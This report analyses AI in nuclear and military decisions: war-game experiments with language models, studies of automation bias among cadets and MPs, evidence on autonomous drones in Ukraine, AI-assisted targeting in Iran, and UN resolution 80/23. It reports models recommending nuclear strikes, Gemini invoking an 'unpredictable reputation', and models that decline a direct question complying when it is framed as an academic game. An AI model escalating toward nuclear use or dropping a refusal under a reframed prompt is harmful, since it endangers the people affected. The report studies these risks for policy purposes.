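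*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two invented countries compete over a resource, each choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Only one has nuclear weapons, and if it launches them, it destroys the other and wins. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models launched far less often when the prompt led them to reason in Japanese rather than English. A government that tested a model only in English could therefore miss how it behaves when an ally uses it in another language.

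Several of the nine models refused to answer when the researcher asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the prompt described the decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse to help a planner with an exercise.

The role a prompt assigns also matters. Payne gave the leaders personalities and told the models that one leader was unpredictable. Gemini was partly following the prompt when it wrote about using its "unpredictable reputation", though the remarks sound alarming and Payne nicknames the model "The Madman".

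Jensen and colleagues measured the effect of the country by changing only its name in the scenario. Averaged over the eight models, the share of nuclear recommendations was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect actual policy rather than bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

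Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect. They raised the nuclear share by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and did not change it significantly for the other five.

A fixed list of options can force a model to give answers it would not otherwise give. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14, the model proposed cooperating under certain conditions, but the original options were only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". Most of the alternatives that models proposed across the full sample were close to an existing option with conditions attached, so the fixed list did not invalidate the main results, though it made the models look more rigid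 than they were.

A model that plays a leader also has a different task from one that assists a leader. In Payne's games, the program carried out whatever the model chose, and the model had a personality, a rival and a score. An assistant drafts an assessment or a list of options, which a person can ignore. Jensen and colleagues' test is closer to assisting, since the model makes a recommendation that is not carried out. But they tested general models with a single multiple-choice question, while a military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools. Neither experiment measured what a person would do with a model's advice.

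### Whether an automated threat frightens people more

Schelling's commitment argument implies that an automated nuclear threat is harder to dismiss than one a leader can still call off. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this on 117 British members of parliament (MPs) and two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people.

In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack, and Western intelligence confirms that the system is on. Each member of the public saw one version, and each MP saw both in random order.

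The effects are measured in percentage points. In the first public sample, people's average estimate of the chance of Russian nuclear use was 12.3 points higher when the threat was automated. If the average had been 40% under human control, a 12.3-point increase would bring it to 52.3%, while a 12.3% increase would bring it only to about 45%.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an essay for a wider audience, puts this effect at over 13 points. In the journal article, "over thirteen" is the result for a different question, about how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed within the limits. The difference between 12.3 and 13 hardly matters, but the difference between the questions does, because one is about whether a threat is believable and the other is about whether the machine is safe.

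The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, or about ten or eleven people in a group of 117. Chance alone would be fairly unlikely to produce a difference this large, but another sample of MPs could easily show a noticeably smaller or larger effect.

However, the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable. In a 2025 draft of the article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that the MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5% with Putin in control and 39.1% with the computer. This is a problem for the theory that automation works by making the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.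 There is no direct evidence yet for either explanation.

The public results have a similar weakness. In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. For the second sample, the researchers removed a sentence saying a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

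The draft also includes a vaguer threat, in which Putin warns NATO to stay away without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the first public sample, 54% supported crossing the red line after this warning, compared with 45% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. A leader can therefore gain some leverage just by mentioning nuclear weapons, without a dangerous machine.

These experiments give some support to the fear that a government might see an advantage in automating a launch, but they suggest that the advantage would be modest. In a real crisis, the hardest part of gaining it would be persuading others that the government had given up control. The scenario removes this difficulty because Western intelligence tells the participants that the system is on.

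### How often people accept bad advice from a machine

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide from the shape of an airplane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which could be wrong, and participants could change their answer. Their susceptibility to automation bias depended on how much they knew about AI. The pattern resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject tend to be overconfident.

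For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten airplanes. The researchers told participants either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that this was still under way.

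Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easy trials in which the AI disagreed with their first answer, and civilians did so in 9.0%. These totals include trials in which the AI was right. In a separate analysis of trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice, was far more common. It occurred in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the civilians'. These totals again include trials without correct advice, so the share of correct advice that people rejected was even higher. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but note that some participants may simply have trusted what they saw.

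One hope for AI in early warning is that it could show a frightened crew that an alarm is false, but this helps only if the crew believes it. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting correct information from a machine.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, may have helped. But in their statistical model, neither a person's background in AI nor their accuracy in the practice rounds predicted the errors, so something else about the cadets may explain the difference. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people gained experience with AI in between.

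The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made almost no difference. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the label is accurate, but it makes the cadets easier to mislead if a supplier exaggerates how well it has tested a system.

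Podvig's worry that reliable equipment makes operators less careful also has some support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The airplane task covers only errors in which people follow a wrong recommendation. People can also fail to act because the machine gave no alert, which the experiment could not measure. A warning crew making this error would overlook signs of an attack because the software had not raised an alarm.

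### What people think of autonomous weapons

Surveys can show what people want or fear without putting them under pressure. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research showing that public opposition to lethal autonomous weapons is high but can shift. They also cite a 2024 study by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, who found that Americans tend to see such weapons as prone to accidents. In Onderco and Zutt's 2021 survey of 85 experts from around the world, a large majority thought that technologies like AI make unintended nuclear escalation more likely.

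Politicians may worry less than voters that automation raises the risk of accidental nuclear use. The MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment put that risk at 28.2% with an automated system and 26.3% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The public saw a much larger gap. The MPs may expect a government to test such a system thoroughly before using it. They may also overestimate how much they know about the ways such systems fail.

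Public opposition is a reason for elected governments to consider limits on autonomous weapons. It is poor evidence of how often these weapons fail, because most people have never used one or seen data on their errors. If opinion shifts easily, it is also a weak basis for a rule that has to last through a war.

### What a person's approval would catch

A rule that requires only a person's approval would prevent some mistakes. In the airplane experiment, cadets refused wrong advice about 11 times out of 12. But they could check the advice because they had a picture of the airplane and a guide to its features. In the harder trials, the researchers hid one of the features completely, so the participants could not tell whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues left those trials out of their measure of automation bias for that reason.

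The situation of a president who sees only a summary of merged sensor data would be closer to the harder trials. Requiring the president's approval under those conditions adds little protection. For the president to be a real safeguard, a rule would also have to provide evidence that did not pass through the same software, and enough time to examine it.

Adding a second person helps only if that person judges independently. If two cadets each had an 8.3% chance of accepting the same wrong advice, and neither knew the other's answer, both would accept it about 0.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% if the second cadet always followed the first. Many military procedures require two people, but an officer who sees a superior's approval on the screen is not an independent check.

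The experiments with language models point to an earlier problem. Software may already have chosen which options to show by the time a person is asked to approve one. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* similarly argues that pledges to keep a human in the loop do not address several dangerous uses of AI in nuclear command. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that, as a precaution, staff could run the same question several times, change the order of the options and show the leader how much the answers varied. They could also let the model propose something that is not on the list. These precautions would reveal some of the cases in which the advice was arbitrary, but they would not prove that it was good.

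The results of the two kinds of experiment can't be multiplied to estimate how often consulting a model would end in an order to use nuclear weapons. If a model recommended nuclear use in 2% of its answers and officers followed bad advice 8.3% of the time, the result would be about 0.17% of consultations. But the 8.3% comes from cadets looking at pictures of airplanes, and an officer would probably examine a proposal for a nuclear strike much more closely. On the other hand, a language model might be more persuasive than the adviser in the airplane task, because it can argue for its recommendation and that adviser only gave an opinion.

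People are not a fixed standard of restraint for judging the models either. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups that could hack the other side's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. That is far below the 76% in Payne's games, but the scenarios, choices and scoring differed too much for the gap to show how much more dangerous the models are.

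The participants knew they could not start a war. The cadets were students who earned a little course credit, and most MPs would have no part in a decision to use force against Russia. Real leaders would be afraid, tired and arguing with their advisers. Fear could make them more cautious than people in a survey, or more willing to trust a machine whose answers sounded certain.

Jensen and colleagues call for experiments that combine people and models. A useful one would give serving officers a simulated nuclear alarm, with the same time and sensor data, and let only some of them consult a model that was sometimes wrong. Researchers could then compare the two groups' decisions. If the officers with the model recognized fewer false alarms, a requirement for human approval would be a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. If they recognized more, keeping AI out of nuclear warning entirely would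 mean giving up that improvement.

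## Field observation of autonomous functions in weapons now in use

The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East expose military AI to conditions that experiments with cadets or chatbots cannot reproduce. But outsiders usually see only wreckage, a crater or a video, so they have to infer whether a person or software chose the target.

### The drone over Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone flew toward a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone had no pilot. Ukrainian officers and experts told Kramer that people had programmed it to fly to that station. Once it was close, software picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

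The drones that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas, so nobody could have steered them by radio. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site in exile, adds that one of the drones flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. In the wreckage, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a computer from the American chip maker Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Its memory was not encrypted, and officials said they could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code showing which kinds of objects it had been trained to recognize and attack.

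The missing antenna rules out a pilot steering by radio but does not show that the drone chose its target, because some older pilotless drones just fly to coordinates. The chip is also ambiguous evidence, because the drone needed it to compare the terrain with its stored images. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, still called it "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code seems like better proof, because a drone that only flies to coordinates does not need a list of targets. But the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, and it shows what the software could do, not what it did in the last seconds of that flight. A recording of the camera image with the software's choices marked on it would be much stronger evidence, but neither Kramer nor Meduza mentions one.

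Only the hardware has been independently confirmed. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Autonomy is still the most likely explanation, because the radio silence, the missing antennas, the chip and the reported code are all consistent with it.

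It is less clear that autonomy caused the deaths. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. If so, the three people died because of a navigation error, and the software had not picked them as its target. People had picked the gas station, and local air defense officials said Russia was testing its autonomous drones on gas stations and military recruitment centers. Russia was also hitting gas stations with other weapons. Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* describes a strike three days earlier, hundreds of kilometers from the front, in which a Geran drone weighing about 200 kilograms injured six people. A rule against letting software choose which tank to hit would not have stopped commanders from attacking these stations.

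### What counts as confirmed

In the same week as Kramer's article, Hürriyet Daily News reported "no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons". The same report said that some armies already use them, for example to defend warships against missiles, but are not known to have used them against people. The two statements are consistent only if the first refers to weapons that target people.

The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents whose entries are partly AI-generated. *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) lists the Zaporizhzhia strike among the first "confirmed cases" in which an AI weapon killed people without human supervision. The entry's only basis for "confirmed" is a news article whose sources were confident.

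Even people who accept every detail of Kramer's account can classify the strike differently, depending on what they consider the target. If it was the gas station, a person selected it and the software only refined the aim. If it was a propane tank, the software selected it, and the drone was an autonomous weapon system. Neither interpretation involves a machine targeting people, which is what worries the Red Cross most. The August statement by Laurent Gisel of the ICRC that he knew of no confirmed case is therefore consistent with the article.

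Ukrainian use of the word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, found that Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy and that its military often called any unmanned system "autonomous". UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* describes Ukrainian drones that "autonomously" shoot down Russian attack drones. The technology automates 95% of the interception, but an operator selects the target.

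A similar argument followed a UN report on Libya. In March 2021, a panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had pursued retreating fighters and supply convoys the year before, using remotely piloted aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel wrote that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. News outlets around the world reported that an autonomous drone might have killed people for the first time.

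The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but did not identify a case in which one had found its own target or killed a person. The panel's use of "or" when listing the weapons also leaves unclear which weapon hit which convoy. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes the button. Debris could show that a Kargu-2 was used in Libya, but not which mode it was in.

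A reported Ukrainian drone test comes closer to the Red Cross's line than the strike in Zaporizhzhia does. In June 2026, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine had once sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator Mode" that left everything there dead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. If the account is right, AI-controlled drones killed soldiers about two years before the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was close to seeing this happen. But Kokhanovskyy supplies drone technology and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, so he had reasons to make the weapon sound formidable.

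Russia's V2U drone is better documented. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from April 2026, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained cellular modems, but those from October and November had no way to communicate with an operator. They carried the same Nvidia computer as the drones in Zaporizhzhia and reportedly ran a neural network that could recognize vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

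CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. The incident would be especially disturbing if software made the decision to attack. But V2Us intercepted a month later still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the drones.

Observers can also overestimate autonomy. CSIS looked at reports that Russia's Lancet drone was using AI to steer its final approach when hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the maneuvers looked more like those of a human pilot. Telling the two apart will become harder as software comes to fly more like a human pilot.

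### Jamming and the last few hundred meters

Most of the AI in the war's drones is used only for terminal guidance. The pilot chooses and locks onto a target, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way if jamming cuts the radio link. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that drones fly the last few hundred meters this way, unaffected by jamming. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, who said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometers away without this guidance.

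A fiber-optic cable also defeats jamming, but its weight reduces the drone's payload and endurance. The drone still needs a pilot, and pilots have become prime targets. Stronger jamming creates a reason to automate more than the final approach. If the link fails 500 meters from a target, the pilot has probably already locked on, but if it fails five kilometers away, the pilot may never see the target, and only a drone that can find one by itself is useful.

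Software can take over part of the choice of target even when a pilot is involved. Mex said his system had learned to recognize cars and motorcycles. If he marks a point during the approach, two or three kilometers from a car, the system adjusts the aim to the car. With several cars on the road, it might determine which one the drone hits.

CSIS's 2025 study, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. An official had earlier told Reuters that manually controlled drones succeeded 30–50% of the time, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Autonomous navigation makes a hit at least 3.5 times as likely using CSIS's baseline, but 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely using the official's.

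These comparisons are not controlled. Pilots may save the more expensive drones for good weather or easy targets, and manufacturers benefit from high numbers. CSIS also notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", so a successful strike may land some distance from the point the pilot chose.

In September 2026, Ukraine published the results of a more standardized test. In the test, described in the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*, drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometers, detect a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it. The pilots took their hands off the controls for the attack, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, and a system passed if it hit the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. The OECD's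 *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026) reports that six of the seven passed.

Three attempts are too few to measure reliability. A system that hits half the time would pass this test half the time, and one that hits 70% of the time would fail it about one time in five. As described, the test measured only whether a drone could hit the right vehicle and did not check whether it would avoid attacking the wrong one.

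The use of AI in Ukrainian drones has spread quickly. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance grew tenfold between January and September 2026, but its announcement doesn't give the starting number.

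The Hornet, an American-designed attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometers, seems to give software the largest role. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), published by the defense publisher Janes, reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months, or over 100 a day. A defense source told Janes that most of these strikes used AI for guidance and targeting. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets toward "a rough target area" and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them".

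If Brown is right and nobody approves the individual targets, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon system. Ukraine may then have used such weapons, mainly against military vehicles, on a far larger scale than Russia has in Zaporizhzhia. But the ministry says that a human still decides whether to strike. An operator may be approving each target over a video link, or the ministry may count the launch as the decision. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) cautions that AI's precise role in these attacks is very difficult to know.

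Wreckage may not show whether a person or software chose the target. A drone with neither a radio nor a fiber-optic cable cannot have had a pilot at the end of its flight, but a drone with either one may still have chosen its own target. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that the computer's memory was readable. Ukraine encrypts its own drone software to stop Russia from copying it, and if Russia did the same, investigators might learn little more than which chip was on board. Hit rates do not help either, because a strike counts as a hit whether a person or software chose the target.

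### When a person approves the strike

In Iran, the debate has been mostly about decision support. The American military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines battlefield data and helps identify targets. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Arab News. He also said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

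A pace of 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show that people approved strikes without checking the targets, because many people can work at once. If checking a target took one person half an hour, about 21 people on duty at all times could check 1,000 in a day. Planners had probably also prepared many of the targets before the war. To find out whether people checked the targets, investigators would need to know how many reviewers there were and see their logs.

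More evidence of superficial checking comes from Gaza, though the sources are press reports. According to Arab News, machine learning helped Israeli analysts propose up to 100 targets in a day, whereas they had previously found about 50 in a year. The Israeli outlet +972 reported that a system called Lavender generated vast lists of targets, with only cursory human checks.

The worst known error of the Iran war was a US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Arab News reports that the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them children, while Newsweek reports that it killed about 120 children. The two numbers may be compatible, because the Arab News count includes adults. The United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike, and the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by November 26.

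Unnamed US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to press reports summarized by Newsweek. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Outdated intelligence can cause a disaster without AI, as it did in 1999 when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav military office. If someone warned that the building in Minab was a school and was ignored, the failure was in how the command handled objections. Over-reliance on AI would be automation bias, which the experiments with cadets and civilians also found.

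More than one of these may be true. If Maven displayed an outdated record of the building, even a careful officer who checked the same database would have seen the same record.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. That may be correct, but the public cannot check it without the strike records, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. A supplier that does not know how a customer used its model can hardly vouch for how carefully people checked the output.

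Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in the year, allegedly because it refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. Such a refusal would not prevent a strike like the one in Minab if a person approved the strike.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI makes people feel less responsible for mistakes, even though it does not change who is responsible, and that this could make them more willing to use force. The number of strikes cannot show whether this happened in Iran, because a military at war has many other reasons to attack more targets. Interviews with the people who approved the strikes might be more informative.

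### Whether precise autonomy would spare civilians

According to Kramer, some experts argue that future weapons should be required to have AI. This goes further than the weapons maker Palmer Luckey, who prefers smart weapons to dumb ones. A drone with recognition software could turn away from an ambulance that drove into view after the launch, unlike an artillery shell or a drone that has lost its radio link and has no such software.

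Higher hit rates in Ukraine could also save lives where civilians live near the target, because fewer explosives would go astray. At a 15% hit rate, an army needs almost seven drones for each hit, and nearly six of them miss. At 75%, it misses only once for every three hits. But many of the earlier misses probably fell on fields along the front, and AI also lets drones reach roads and towns far behind it, where more civilians may be at risk.

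Precision helps civilians only if the people who program the weapon want to spare them. The code in Zaporizhzhia reportedly listed propane tanks as targets, so a more accurate drone might have caused a larger explosion at the gas station. For this reason, Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* accepts autonomous weapons against military targets and says the gravest danger is governments deliberately using them against civilians.

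A well-meaning user faces a different problem because most vehicles on an ordinary road are civilian. Suppose a drone searches a supply road with 50 military trucks and 950 civilian vehicles. If its software recognizes 95% of the military trucks and mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles for them, it will mark about 48 military trucks and 19 civilian vehicles as targets, so more than a quarter of its targets would be civilian. The same software would be far safer on a road that only the military uses, so an error rate means little without information about where the weapon operates.

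An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error on a 200-kilometer flight could turn a drone into a threat to civilians or friendly forces. The expert expects operators to still be needed in the medium term.

To assess the argument for autonomy, researchers need data on civilians killed and wounded per military target destroyed, both for autonomous drones and for the weapons commanders would otherwise use in the same places. The drones would probably do better than artillery, but might not do better than a skilled pilot who has a clear picture. Researchers also need the total number of attacks, because more attacks can lead to more civilian casualties even if each attack is more accurate.

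Ukraine already has material for part of such a study. A former deputy defense minister said AI analyzed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. Researchers could show pilots and targeting software the same recordings, including scenes with buses, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and compare how often each would attack the wrong target. They would need an independent team to establish what was in each scene. The recordings would also have to include places where drones found nothing to attack, because software that performs well on footage of tanks may still mistakenly detect a target on an empty road.

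## Texts and votes on nuclear command

Governments, campaigners and researchers have proposed at least eight safeguards for AI in nuclear command. Some cover only a leader's decision whether to use nuclear weapons, while others extend to early warning or research on future weapons. None is in a treaty yet.

| Safeguard | What it would require or forbid | What it would still allow | What it leaves undefined |
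|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of the launch decision (Biden and Xi, 2024) | A person decides on nuclear use | Any AI in warning, planning and communications | What the person has to know |
| Human involvement in informing and executing the decision (United States, Britain and France, 2022) | A person takes part in every critical step | AI in those steps alongside a person, and in all other steps without one | Which steps are critical |
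| Human control of all nuclear command systems (UN resolution 80/23, 2025) | People control and oversee each system | AI in any of them | What counts as oversight |
| Firebreaks | A barrier between software and escalation | AI advice at every stage | Where the barriers go |
| Fail-safe reviews | Each state examines its own forces | Whatever the state decides to keep | What happens to the findings |
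| Lower alert levels | Weapons take longer to prepare for launch | AI everywhere | How much longer, and for which weapons |
| Treaty against "reckless integration" (Rome Declaration, 2026) | Reckless uses of AI | Careful uses | "Reckless" |
| Ban on developing AI-enabled nuclear weapons | Research on weapons that can fire without approval | Probably AI in warning and analysis | Which systems count as weapons |

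### Three pledges and one radar track

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the pledge and the Chinese government repeated it in its own summary, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai's report *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì sự kiểm*. Neither president explained how the pledge would work in practice.

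The American pledge of 2022 is older and broader. In its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, as quoted in Lawfare's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*. The pledge therefore covers what happens both before and after a decision. Britain and France use nearly the same words about their own decisions.

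To see how much the scope matters, suppose that part of an old rocket falls out of orbit, as one did off Oregon in October 1979. Software labels the radar track as a missile with 95% confidence. Officers call the president, who has a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

Biden and Xi's wording would allow all of this, because the president is a person and is free to refuse. The pledge would still be met even if nobody in the warning center had looked at the track and nobody had told the president that the 95% came from a machine.

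Under the American pledge, the label clearly informs the president's decision. If it also counts as "critical", an officer has to approve it before it goes further. An officer stopped the real alarm at about this point. But the pledge does not specify what the officer must see. An officer who looks only at the software's display could approve the label and add almost no protection, much like the cadets who had to identify an airplane with one of its features hidden.

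Resolution 80/23 calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, so it covers the radar software whether or not the label is critical, as well as the software that routes orders and probably some maintenance tools. However, it may require less for this track, because a supervisor who watches the software run and can switch it off arguably provides oversight while being only on the loop. The American pledge covers fewer systems but requires a human in the loop where it applies.

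The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes minimum conditions that would make even the narrow pledge useful here. Decision-makers would have to know when AI had produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Under those conditions, a president could ask whether the satellites had detected a launch and would learn that they had not. This would probably protect better against a false alarm than extending an undefined "oversight" to every database in the nuclear forces.

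### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico proposed the resolution, and the General Assembly adopted it on December 1, 2025. The full text is *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

The first three of the preamble's nine paragraphs are about disarmament. The Assembly reaffirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons is an absolute guarantee against their use. It recalls an earlier call for all states to consider ways of preventing nuclear war, then asks for urgent steps to reduce the risk, adding that such steps are no substitute for disarmament. A nuclear-armed state that voted yes would therefore have endorsed these statements on disarmament as well as a rule about AI.

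In the fourth paragraph, the Assembly notes that states are putting AI into a broad range of military systems. In the fifth, it worries that AI-driven decision-making could weaken human control, distort the information people rely on and shorten the time to respond, above all when leaders decide whether to launch. The concern about response time is the time-compression argument.

The sixth paragraph lists technical weaknesses of AI, including malfunctions, intrusion by outsiders and hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact). It also lists automation bias as affecting training data and the design of algorithms. But automation bias is a tendency of the people who use a system, so better data would not remove it.

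In the next two paragraphs, the Assembly takes note of the statement by Biden and Xi, with an appeal for similar declarations, and of the British and French pledge. It thus cites commitments by all five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty except Russia. The last paragraph of the preamble covers the benefits of AI, but only for disarmament, such as better verification and transparency.

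Four operative paragraphs follow:

1. The Assembly demands that human control and oversight continue over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means that the demand also applies to systems that contain no AI, such as the Soviet Perimeter.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies under which AI-equipped command systems stay under human control and never initiate a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also asks them to inform other states voluntarily, without prejudice to their national security.
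3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which existing disarmament forums and treaty meetings would develop.
4. It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

The second paragraph is the most demanding, because it asks governments to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control. To operationalize it, a government would have to describe what an officer checks, with what information and at what stage. But the exception for national security lets a government keep these details secret. The paragraph addresses "nuclear-weapon States", which in the Non-Proliferation Treaty means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so on a strict reading it does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

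The Assembly did not ask anyone to remove AI from a system, lower an alert level or accept an inspection.

### Who voted against it, and why

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. Another 22 of the 193 member states did not vote.

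The margin had been almost the same in the First Committee a few weeks earlier, at 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) also records separate Assembly votes on two paragraphs. The list of AI's technical weaknesses passed by 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions, and the decision to return to the subject a year later passed by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The record shows no separate vote on the demand for human control, so the totals do not show how many of the 53 governments that opposed the resolution or abstained would have accepted that demand alone.

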